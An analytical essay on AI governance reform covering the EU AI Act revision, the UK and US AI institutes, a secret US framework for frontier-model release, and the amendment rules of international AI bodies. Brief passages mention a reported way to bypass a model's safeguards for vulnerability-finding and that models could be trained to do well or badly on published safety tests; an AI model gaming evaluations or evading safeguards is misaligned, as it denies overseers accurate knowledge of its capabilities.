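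The revision extended many of the Act's allowances for small firms to companies with up to about 750 staff, which can now submit simpler technical documents and face lower maximum fines. Companies of every size must still help their employees understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that this understanding reaches a sufficient level.

Other changes made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that create realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The bans cover tools made for the purpose, as well as general tools that predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers added these bans, which the Commission had not proposed, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Because a bill was already under way, they could respond within a year without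 waiting for the Commission to propose another.

The AI Office also gained powers. It now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand documents and impose fines. A later Commission could not remove these powers by itself, because they are now in a law, not just in the decision that created the Office.

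Lawmakers left most of the Act's structure alone, including the risk levels, the list of sensitive uses and the duties for general-purpose models above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August as planned, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). Banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but still had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

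### A correction, a delay or a retreat?

Supporters think the EU corrected an unworkable timetable in time. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the new dates will help ensure that standards are in place before the rules apply. This is a good argument for postponing, but it depends on CEN and CENELEC finishing the standards. If they miss December 2027 too, lawmakers will again have to choose between postponing the rules and applying them without the standards. Companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 got little for it, so fewer may prepare for the next deadline.

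In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave the EU more time. Most of the duties are indeed the same as before. But lawmakers disagree about whether those duties are a flaw, whereas nearly all of them agreed that the timetable was. "Cosmetic" also understates the importance of the new bans and the AI Office's powers.

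Others object that the EU should not have reopened the law. The Greens and the Left said it had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the ban on nudification apps. Critics quoted in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". In Germany, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026) described the deal as loosening the rules for industry.

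There is some evidence for this fear. The exemption for machinery was not in the Commission's proposal, and manufacturers gained it during the negotiations. But lawmakers also rejected a change that would have weakened the Act. Companies can declare that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, and the Commission wanted to stop requiring them to register such systems in a public database. The final law keeps the requirement and only shortens the form. The fear may prove better founded in later revisions, since four of the Parliament's groups complained that this one did not go far enough.

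| Change | Flaw recognised | Who had to agree | Time taken | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | April 2025, when the first standards deadline passed | Commission, Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | 15 months | Formal amendment |
| Bans on sexual images made without consent | Urgently from early 2026 | The same | Under a year | Formal amendment, added to a bill already under way |
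| Duties for high-risk systems | Disputed | The same | – | Mostly no change |

### A code that can change without a new law

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in another way. The Code is an example of layering. The AI Office can organise a revision without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. The Commission then consults a board of national officials and judges whether the new text covers the Act's duties.

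A revised Code could update test methods or incident reports quickly, but it could not add to the duties in the Act. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, which might have given the Code more weight. According to Marcelin, only harmonised standards bring a presumption that a company complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

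Companies can also refuse to sign the Code. In 2025 Meta did, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A stricter version would bind only the companies that accepted it, much as the IAEA's Additional Protocol binds only the states that join. The AI Office therefore has to consider how many signatories it might lose by tightening the Code.

But the Office has more leverage over companies than the IAEA has over states. A company that rejects the Code still has to meet the Act's duties, and the Commission could find that an old version no longer covers them, so companies could no longer use it to prove compliance. This gives companies a reason to accept revisions, as long as they expect the Commission to enforce the Act.

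## Are national AI safety institutes too easy to change?

Three EU institutions had to approve the revision of the AI Act, but in Britain and the United States, a single minister could rename the national AI safety institute and change its focus. Ministers can therefore quickly correct mistakes in an institute's design or remove parts that work.

### What changed in 2025

The British institute grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had funded with £100 million in 2023. In the founding paper, the government promised to keep funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. In February 2025, seven months after Labour took power, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name. He said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal uses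 of AI with the Home Office. Researchers continued to test models for the main dangers the founders had listed, such as help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to maintain Inspect, their free software for running such tests.

The American institute changed more. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 alongside President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order, including its compute threshold, within hours of returning to office, as Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. The institute survived because NIST's existing powers allowed it to run the institute without the order. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

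| Body | Legal basis | Money | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (2023) | Government policy paper | £100 million to start | Testing models; research on misuse, social harms and loss of control |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Ministerial announcement | About £66 million a year | Similar tests, with more on crime and national security |
| US AI Safety Institute (2023) | Commerce Department decision | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Testing models; writing safety guidance |
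| CAISI (2025) | Commerce Department decision | Probably a similar amount at first | Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; assessing foreign models; opposing burdensome foreign rules |

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, and the American one has always had far fewer.

Model testing survived both changes. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI kept these agreements, and by May 2026 it had extended pre-release testing to more companies, according to Loesel. No law required this, but the new governments, like their predecessors, wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the companies were willing to continue. That is mildly encouraging, but neither institute has yet faced a government that saw no use for testing.

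The institutes have only one veto player, the current minister, so their rules will be whatever that minister wants. Suppose a government that wants a testing level of 80 on the earlier scale loses an election to one that wants 30. If one minister decides, the level falls to 30 after the election and may return to 80 after the next one. If both parties had to agree to any change, it would stay at 80.

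### What the US government did in 2026

In 2026 the White House made its most important decisions about advanced models outside CAISI. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

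The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. This is layering, because the White House added a new process alongside CAISI without changing CAISI itself.

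Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. The firm knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic called the problem narrow, but it shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in real time.

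The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, as DW reported. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on time at the start of August, but it has not published the text. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump also signed an agreement in September with Elon Musk, OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

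The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Some of the companies were already doing some of this. The agreement says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, but until then a signatory can drop them without breaking any rule.

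### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, which published his more detailed version of the argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

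Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. Together, the administration's steps amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one and Congress had not authorised any of them. Other developers could see from the Anthropic case what might happen if they refused. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of releasing it openly as planned. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

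People with very different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the scheme involuntary licensing in June. Fortune (2026) quoted Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

The administration's reply is in the order, which states that nothing in the section on advanced models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also read the order as stopping short of licensing. Going by the text alone, this reading is right, because a developer can release a model without anyone's permission. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the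 order's framework is sound but should have been compulsory.

Another explanation is that the action against Anthropic was personal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials used the law against a company they had been feuding with over military uses of its models. If so, other developers have less to fear, and "licensing" may be the wrong word for what happened.

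OpenAI's behaviour supports Conner, because the company had no such feud and still held back its model when officials asked. But one request to one company shows only that the government can obtain a delay; it doesn't show that every release needs approval. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The complaint is about who holds the power and whether anyone can check how they use it.

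### How can anyone correct a rule they cannot read?

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September to learn what the framework contained, which companies took part and what legal authority it rested on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages that month, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

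On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 are messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argues that releasing the records could cause "grave damage" to national security and would expose confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

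Secrecy makes the framework easy to change but hard to correct. Officials could presumably rewrite seven pages in a day. But a rule is reformable only if people know a procedure for correcting it, and outsiders know neither the procedure nor the rule. Officials will also hear mostly about errors that make the framework too strict. A developer that finds the threshold too strict will complain, but one that finds it too lax has no reason to, and independent researchers cannot check. As Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in a post on X, a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it.

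The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that in July it was a broad system for coordinating repairs. By 14 August, a government fact sheet described it only as a way to sort reports for an existing platform. Because the government described the clearinghouse in public, critics could compare the two versions and question whether the Treasury had the authority to run it, though they may not have caused the change.

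The NSA has good reason to keep its cyber tests secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on published tests, and attackers might learn from them. But this does not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can appeal. Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, published or classified, needs an authority that can update its criteria as the technology changes. Publishing the procedure while classifying the test questions would let outsiders judge whether that authority was doing its job.

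### Why founders tie their successors' hands

Founders often give up some control of an institution to keep later opponents from controlling it. Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) describes how they do this with American agencies. They write in detailed legal duties, fixed terms for the leaders and limits on political oversight, even if these make the agency work less well. Opponents usually have enough votes to demand a say in the design too, and they add procedures that slow the agency down.

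Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 with five commissioners serving seven-year terms. The law also made the commission invite outside groups to draft its safety standards before it could write its own. This process was so slow that the commission produced very few standards, but Congress did not drop the requirement until 1981. Founders who protect an agency by law can therefore also give it flaws that only another law can remove.

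Even so, many American agencies close. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed agencies from their creation and found that 62 per cent of those founded since 1946 had ended by 1997. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that 148 of the 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85 per cent, were still operating in 1973, which suggested that agencies almost never closed. But his sample left out everything that had failed before 1923, so it consisted mostly of survivors.

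By Kaufman's figures, about 0.3 per cent of agencies closed each year. If the founding dates of Lewis's agencies were spread evenly, the average one had about 25 years in which to close, which gives a yearly rate of nearly 4 per cent. At that rate, a new agency has roughly a one in four chance of closing within two presidential terms. This is only a rough guide for AI institutes, because the risk of closure changes with age, and anyone counting closures must decide whether a body with a new name and new tasks is still the same body.

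Lewis found that a change in political control was one of the main causes of closure, as Moe would expect, and that agencies with more protection from the president lasted longer. James, Petrovsky and colleagues found a similar pattern among British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 (*The Politics of Agency Death*, 2016). Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and missing performance targets did not make closure more likely.

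So an institute's survival may not depend on how well it does its tests. The British evidence suggests that closures mostly reflect who is in office. If they followed performance instead, easy abolition would be a crude way of correcting mistakes.

### What would protect an institute without freezing it?

A statute is the most obvious protection. In the United States, changing one normally takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, whereas the president alone can change an institute set up by executive action. But a statute protects less than people often assume. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995 without ever repealing the law. The US Agency for International Development also had a basis in statute when the Trump administration closed most of it in 2025 and moved the rest into the State Department.

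In Britain, a government with a majority can repeal any statute, so giving an institute a statutory basis would mainly force ministers to defend the repeal in Parliament. That is still more than they have to do now. In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers announced the end of Public Health England, which had no statute of its own.

Fixed terms protect directors less than they used to. In 2025 Trump removed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the case continued. Multi-year funding probably protects an institute more, because an institute needs money every year whatever its legal status. It would let staff finish research that a new minister disliked, though a parliament could still withdraw the money. Britain's promise of funding for the rest of the decade was a useful signal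 but was not binding.

Published methods can outlast the body that wrote them. If Britain closed its institute, other governments and universities could still use Inspect. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, but it can show people how to get around the checks. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) models governments that use AI in their own administration. In the model, standard procedures for checking those systems at first deter open abuse, but later officials learn from them what will pass review, so a hostile government can stay just inside the rules. Developers could learn to pass published safety tests in much the same way. Changing the test questions often, while still publishing the method, would reduce this problem.

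Agreements with companies have lasted so far, but the Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's 2024 agreements covered only two companies and did not require public reporting. Participation is voluntary, so a company can stop when testing becomes inconvenient.

None of these protections is strong alone, but they cover different weaknesses. A reasonable law would establish the institute, give it access to models and require it to publish, while letting staff change the tests, the dangers they look for and the thresholds. The institute could then correct its methods in weeks, and only a legislature could end it. The House bill that would write CAISI into law partly follows this pattern.

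The power to block a model needs more care because, as Loesel warns, any choke point a president builds will pass to that president's successors. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

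### Where the bills stand

Congress has already missed one chance to protect the institute. In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills to write it into law, and more than 60 companies and organisations asked Congress to pass one. The session ended in January 2025 without a final vote on either, and Lutnick changed the institute five months later.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September. The main ones affecting the centre are at different stages:

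- The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June, would also authorise the centre's funding, as Roll Call reported.
- The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would put oversight of advanced models under civilian leadership.
- Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in September, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

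According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI also proposed a stronger CAISI in June, in a plan that would copy state laws such as California's into federal law and then override the states.

No bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis appears to have passed by early December. Democrats will control the next Congress and may be keener on AI legislation than the outgoing majority, but they will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. He may be reluctant to sign, because the law would limit the president's own freedom to change the centre.

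Britain has moved no faster. In November 2024 Kyle promised to make the institute more independent of ministers and to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, but the government introduced no bill to do this in the following year. Germany is setting up its own institute through a decision of its National Security Council. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether the German institute will concentrate on cybersecurity or cover AI safety more broadly.

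| Change | Flaw recognised | Who had to agree | Time taken | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's new focus | Disputed | Ministers | 7 months after the change of government | New practice |
| US institute becomes CAISI | Disputed | Commerce secretary | Under 5 months after the change of president | New practice |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Summer 2026 | Federal agencies | Weeks | New practice |
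| Secret framework for advanced models | August 2026 | White House | Still secret after 4 months | No change |
| Legal basis for the US institute | By 2024 | House, Senate and president | Over 2 years so far | No change |

The two oldest institutes each took on a new focus within months, while attempts to give them a firmer legal basis have stalled for about two years. Founding an institute by ministerial decision avoids a long legislative process, but its supporters may need to get a law passed later, when the government that created it has left office. In the United States, the easiest way to do this may be to add the centre to a bill that the president wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

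## Who could block changes to the new international AI bodies?

A single minister can remake a national safety institute, but international AI bodies answer to dozens of governments, and their founders chose very different rules for changing them. None of these bodies has corrected a recognised flaw yet, and two exist only as treaties that are not in force. The best evidence of who could block a reform therefore comes from their founding texts and the record of similar rules elsewhere.

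| Body | Founding instrument | How to change it | Who can stop a change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Another resolution | Half the states voting, or just over a third on important questions | Working; first review due in 2027–28 |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, September 2024 | Committee of Ministers approves, then every party accepts | The committee, or any one party | Not in force; only the EU has ratified |
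| Network of safety institutes | Joint mission statement, November 2024 | Agreement among members | Any member, but only for itself | Working, under a new name |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty, July 2026 | Council decides by consensus, or by two thirds if that fails | Just over a third of the members voting in the Council | Not known to be in force; China has ratified |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

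The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote. The resolution has no amendment clause, but the Assembly can replace it with another resolution, and no state has a veto. In February 2026 the United States voted against the 40 experts proposed for the panel, but the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2.

Under the resolution, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy, in the session that opens in September 2027. This is weaker than a sunset clause because neither body ends automatically if the Assembly decides nothing. The panel's supporters will therefore probably not have to win a vote to keep it. The review does give critics a known date for proposing changes.

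Funding is easier to block. In the resolution, the Assembly tells the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. Its budget committee normally works by consensus, so a large contributor that could not abolish the panel could still keep it short of staff.

The panel also has no right to see companies' data. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, reports the concern that restricted data would make research on digital technologies harder than climate research. The Assembly could ask companies to share their data, but its resolutions do not bind them. The Assembly can easily change the panel partly because the panel has so little power.

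The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write the summary of each session themselves. A government therefore cannot hold up the summary by refusing to agree to a sentence, which is how the result was held up at the 2026 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This will probably require consensus, which would let a single government block the result.

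### A convention that every party must agree to change

Amending the Council of Europe's AI convention will be much harder once it is in force. Under Article 28 (Council of Europe, 2024), any party can propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers, made up of the organisation's member governments, must approve it. The amendment then takes effect 30 days after all parties have accepted it, so any party can block it by not responding. The United States, Canada and Japan would also be able to do this if they ratified, although they have no vote in the Committee.

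The same clause appears in the Council of Europe's 1981 convention on data protection. In 2018 governments agreed on an update to it. They knew that waiting for every party to accept the update could take for ever, so they allowed it to take effect after five years among the parties that had accepted it, if there were at least 38. Fewer than 38 had accepted it when the five years ended.

The AI convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members. If each party is 95 per cent likely to accept an amendment, the same rough arithmetic as for the WTO gives it a 77 per cent chance of passing with five parties and a 34 per cent chance with all 21 current signatories. The parties would do well to look for errors before more signatories ratify.

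The most obvious flaw in the Council of Europe's AI convention is its limited membership. The signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* include no African country. A state that did not help write the text can join only by invitation, and every party must consent, so any one party can keep such a state out.

The convention leaves ways around Article 28. Each party declares how it will apply the rules to private companies and can change that declaration at any time. The EU and Norway chose to apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A government in Ukraine's position could tighten its own duties without the other parties' consent. The preamble also allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, which could bind only the states that join them, as the Additional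 Protocol does in nuclear inspections. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has the same amendment clause, and governments have updated it by adding protocols.

The parties may fail to agree on rules of procedure, which they must adopt by consensus within 12 months of the convention taking effect. The text sets no penalty for missing this deadline. The 1992 UN climate convention also left its voting rules to its first conference. Its parties could not agree on them in 1995 and have taken most decisions by consensus ever since.

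### China's organisation and the institutes' network

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. They included Russia, Brazil and 10 African states (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

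According to an article-by-article analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO's Council must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Two thirds of the members must attend, so with 38 members, at least 26 must be present, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. If all 38 attended and voted, it would take 26 votes to pass a decision and 13 to block it. Unlike the WTO, where members hardly ever vote, WAICO has no established habit of consensus yet, though it could develop one.

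The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the first few members could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial rules before most of the founders have a vote. Magliveras is right to worry about decisions by so few members, but seems mistaken in fearing that one member of a two-member quorum could decide alone. Decisions need two thirds of the votes, so both members would have to agree.

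China does not appear to have a formal veto, but it started the organisation, hosts it and will probably pay much of the cost. The Council may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals. A member that depends on Chinese funds or technology would hesitate to outvote Beijing. Magliveras does not mention an amendment clause, so it is unclear whether changing the treaty would be as easy as passing a Council decision.

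The network of safety institutes is the most loosely organized of these bodies. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with a joint mission statement rather than a treaty. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name, soon after the American and British institutes had done the same. No member can veto what the others do together, and any member can leave. If the United States left, the others could keep their rules but would lose the partner with the closest ties to most leading developers.

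### What would a one-year deadline do to the amendment rules?

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines and testing methods for such models, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

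*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security partly supports that view. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because the Paris Call is a set of promises, it needs no amendment rule, and any signer can drop out.

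Guterres's deadline is weak because nobody loses anything by missing it, unlike the August date that hurried the revision of the EU's AI Act. He also leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke. The timing is more helpful because a framework finished by November 2027 would be ready for the same Assembly session that reviews the panel and the Dialogue, so governments could bargain over all three at once.

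If governments do meet the deadline, they will probably have given little thought to how the framework can change. Amendment clauses come at the end of a treaty and have no immediate effect, so tired negotiators tend to copy them from an earlier text. Governments that have had no time to study a text are also more likely to want a veto over later additions to it. The United States gave lack of time as its reason for abstaining in the 1963 vote to enlarge the Security Council.

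China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and governments signed the agreement a year later, which makes it the closest thing to a test of how a short deadline affects later reform. The negotiators created only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and left most details to the Council. That is sensible when time is short, because members can change those details by vote. The Council of Europe's negotiators had about two years and still reused an amendment clause from 1981, so extra time does not help unless negotiators use it to work on the amendment rule.

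A one-year framework would be easier to repair if governments kept the main text short, put test methods and thresholds in an annex, and used tacit acceptance for changes to the annex. They would have to agree on that procedure early in the year, before they knew whether it would help or hurt them when later changes came up.

### One central body or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) to assess whether a single organisation should govern AI. Such an organisation would have more political weight and would save governments the expense of sending delegates to many forums. It could also be slow and brittle. Strict rules would deter many states from joining, and rules mild enough for everyone might achieve little. They concluded that a well-designed central body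 could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

Schiff (2026) notes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that separate bodies can adjust faster to local needs, while a central one can make more thorough reforms if it has the capacity and its members can agree.

Veto player theory helps to explain when governments can agree on changes. A central body has one set of veto players, so a government with a grievance on one subject can hold up all the others, as India did when it blocked the WTO's customs agreement over a separate issue. But members of a central body can also trade concessions across subjects, which is how the customs agreement eventually passed. With several bodies, a government can block changes only in those it sits in. When India blocked the nuclear test ban in one forum, Australia took the text to another.

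A choice of forums also helps governments that want weak rules. A state that dislikes the Council of Europe's human rights duties can join WAICO and say it is taking part in AI governance. The number of forums also burdens small countries, because each body holds its own meetings. Kenya, for example, is a UN member, belongs to the institutes' network and has signed the WAICO agreement.

A central body can also exclude states for longer. If a few states founded the only important organisation, their membership and voting rules would determine how much influence other states had, and states that joined later could change those rules only with the founders' consent. When there are several bodies, a state excluded from one can at least join or found another.

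For the next few years, several bodies seem safer than a single universal one, mainly because governments know so little about which design works. Governments can also merge bodies later, as they have often done with other international organisations. Breaking up a universal organisation that no longer works is harder, as WTO members have found. A serious AI accident that needed one quick, binding response would be a strong argument for a single body.

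### Will early rules bind the states that did not write them?

African governments have had little part in designing most of these bodies. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with 13 national AI strategies. Every strategy strongly emphasised development. When governments mentioned risks, they mostly discussed present ones such as disinformation and biased algorithms, and said little about the concentration of power or the loss of human oversight.

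Iluobe and Selvan argue that, because of path dependence, governments that put off dealing with these longer-term risks may have fewer options later. Only one African country belongs to the institutes' network. Iluobe and Selvan also cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. African countries could end up using AI systems shaped by other people's rules, which they call "governance dependency".

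A treaty binds only the states that join it, but a testing standard can affect other states too. If the British and American institutes test a model mainly in English and the developer then releases it worldwide, people in Senegal use a model that nobody may have checked in Wolof. Senegal's government has no seat from which to propose a better test.

The claim about lock-in has less support. Iluobe and Selvan give no example of African governments trying and failing to change a rule, and speeches show what governments emphasise but not what they have asked for in negotiations. The newer bodies are also more open. The UN panel must have balanced geographic representation, and any state can apply to join WAICO.

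Supporters of starting modestly reply that a weak body can be strengthened once more states trust it. The ozone regime is their best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mostly committed governments to cooperate on research. The Montreal Protocol added limits on production two and a half years later, and its parties have repeatedly tightened those limits by adjustment. Scientific bodies can also develop gradually. *International AI Institutions* cites the point that almost two decades of international assessments came before the UN's climate panel.

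The climate convention began much like the ozone convention, but its parties have strengthened it far more slowly. Most of the difference is probably because cutting fossil fuels is harder than replacing the gases in refrigerators. The voting rules also differ, since the climate parties need consensus for most decisions. Starting with a weak agreement is a reasonable choice if the most reluctant member cannot block later efforts to strengthen it. The UN panel could grow if enough states wanted it to, but the Council of Europe's convention probably could not, except through new protocols.

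Starting with light duties may also reduce exclusion, because countries can join early and then vote on the stricter duties. This works only if membership is open.

### What would a veto for the United States and China do?

Many people who want binding limits on AI propose an agency modelled on the IAEA. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies of all kinds. The open questions it lists include whether such bodies should decide by consensus or majority and how they should update their mandates.

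The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has published one of the most detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor smaller ones and track AI chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

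Suppose that both leading countries had to agree to any change in the cap, as each would probably demand, and that training efficiency triples every year. One government wants the cap to allow what 10<sup>25</sup> operations could do when the treaty began, and the other wants it to allow only what 10<sup>23</sup> could do then. The cap is 10<sup>24</sup>, so one wants to raise it, the other wants to lower it, and they cannot agree on any change.

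As efficiency improves, an unchanged cap becomes looser. The stricter government objects from the start, but the more lenient one is content for just over two years, until a run at the cap can do what 10<sup>25</sup> operations once did. After three years efficiency has grown 27-fold, and the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> to be as strict as it was at first. If the lenient government judges distance in orders of magnitude, it will accept nothing below about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so the repaired cap would still be almost four times too loose. By the absorption rule, other members with preferences between the two would make no difference.

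If the cap fell by two thirds every year unless both countries agreed to stop the cut, the same veto would protect the limit, because the government that wanted a looser cap would have to persuade the other. Efficiency growth is hard to predict, so the agency's staff would need some power to adjust the formula.

A double veto would make both countries more willing to sign, because neither could loosen the rules alone and neither would have to fear that a majority would impose duties on it. But it would also let either country block new inspection powers or penalties aimed at it, new rules on techniques such as distillation, and a larger share of the votes for other countries.

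The nuclear powers can tolerate having no veto over changes to the IAEA's Statute because the agency mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, which have the most advanced models. If a majority could rewrite the rules, the United States might expect dozens of WAICO members to vote with China, and China might expect America's allies to vote with the United States. Either could refuse to join or threaten to leave, and an agency without one of them would have little to inspect. Both therefore have something close to a veto even if the treaty doesn't grant one, so a formal veto would give them less additional power than it seems.

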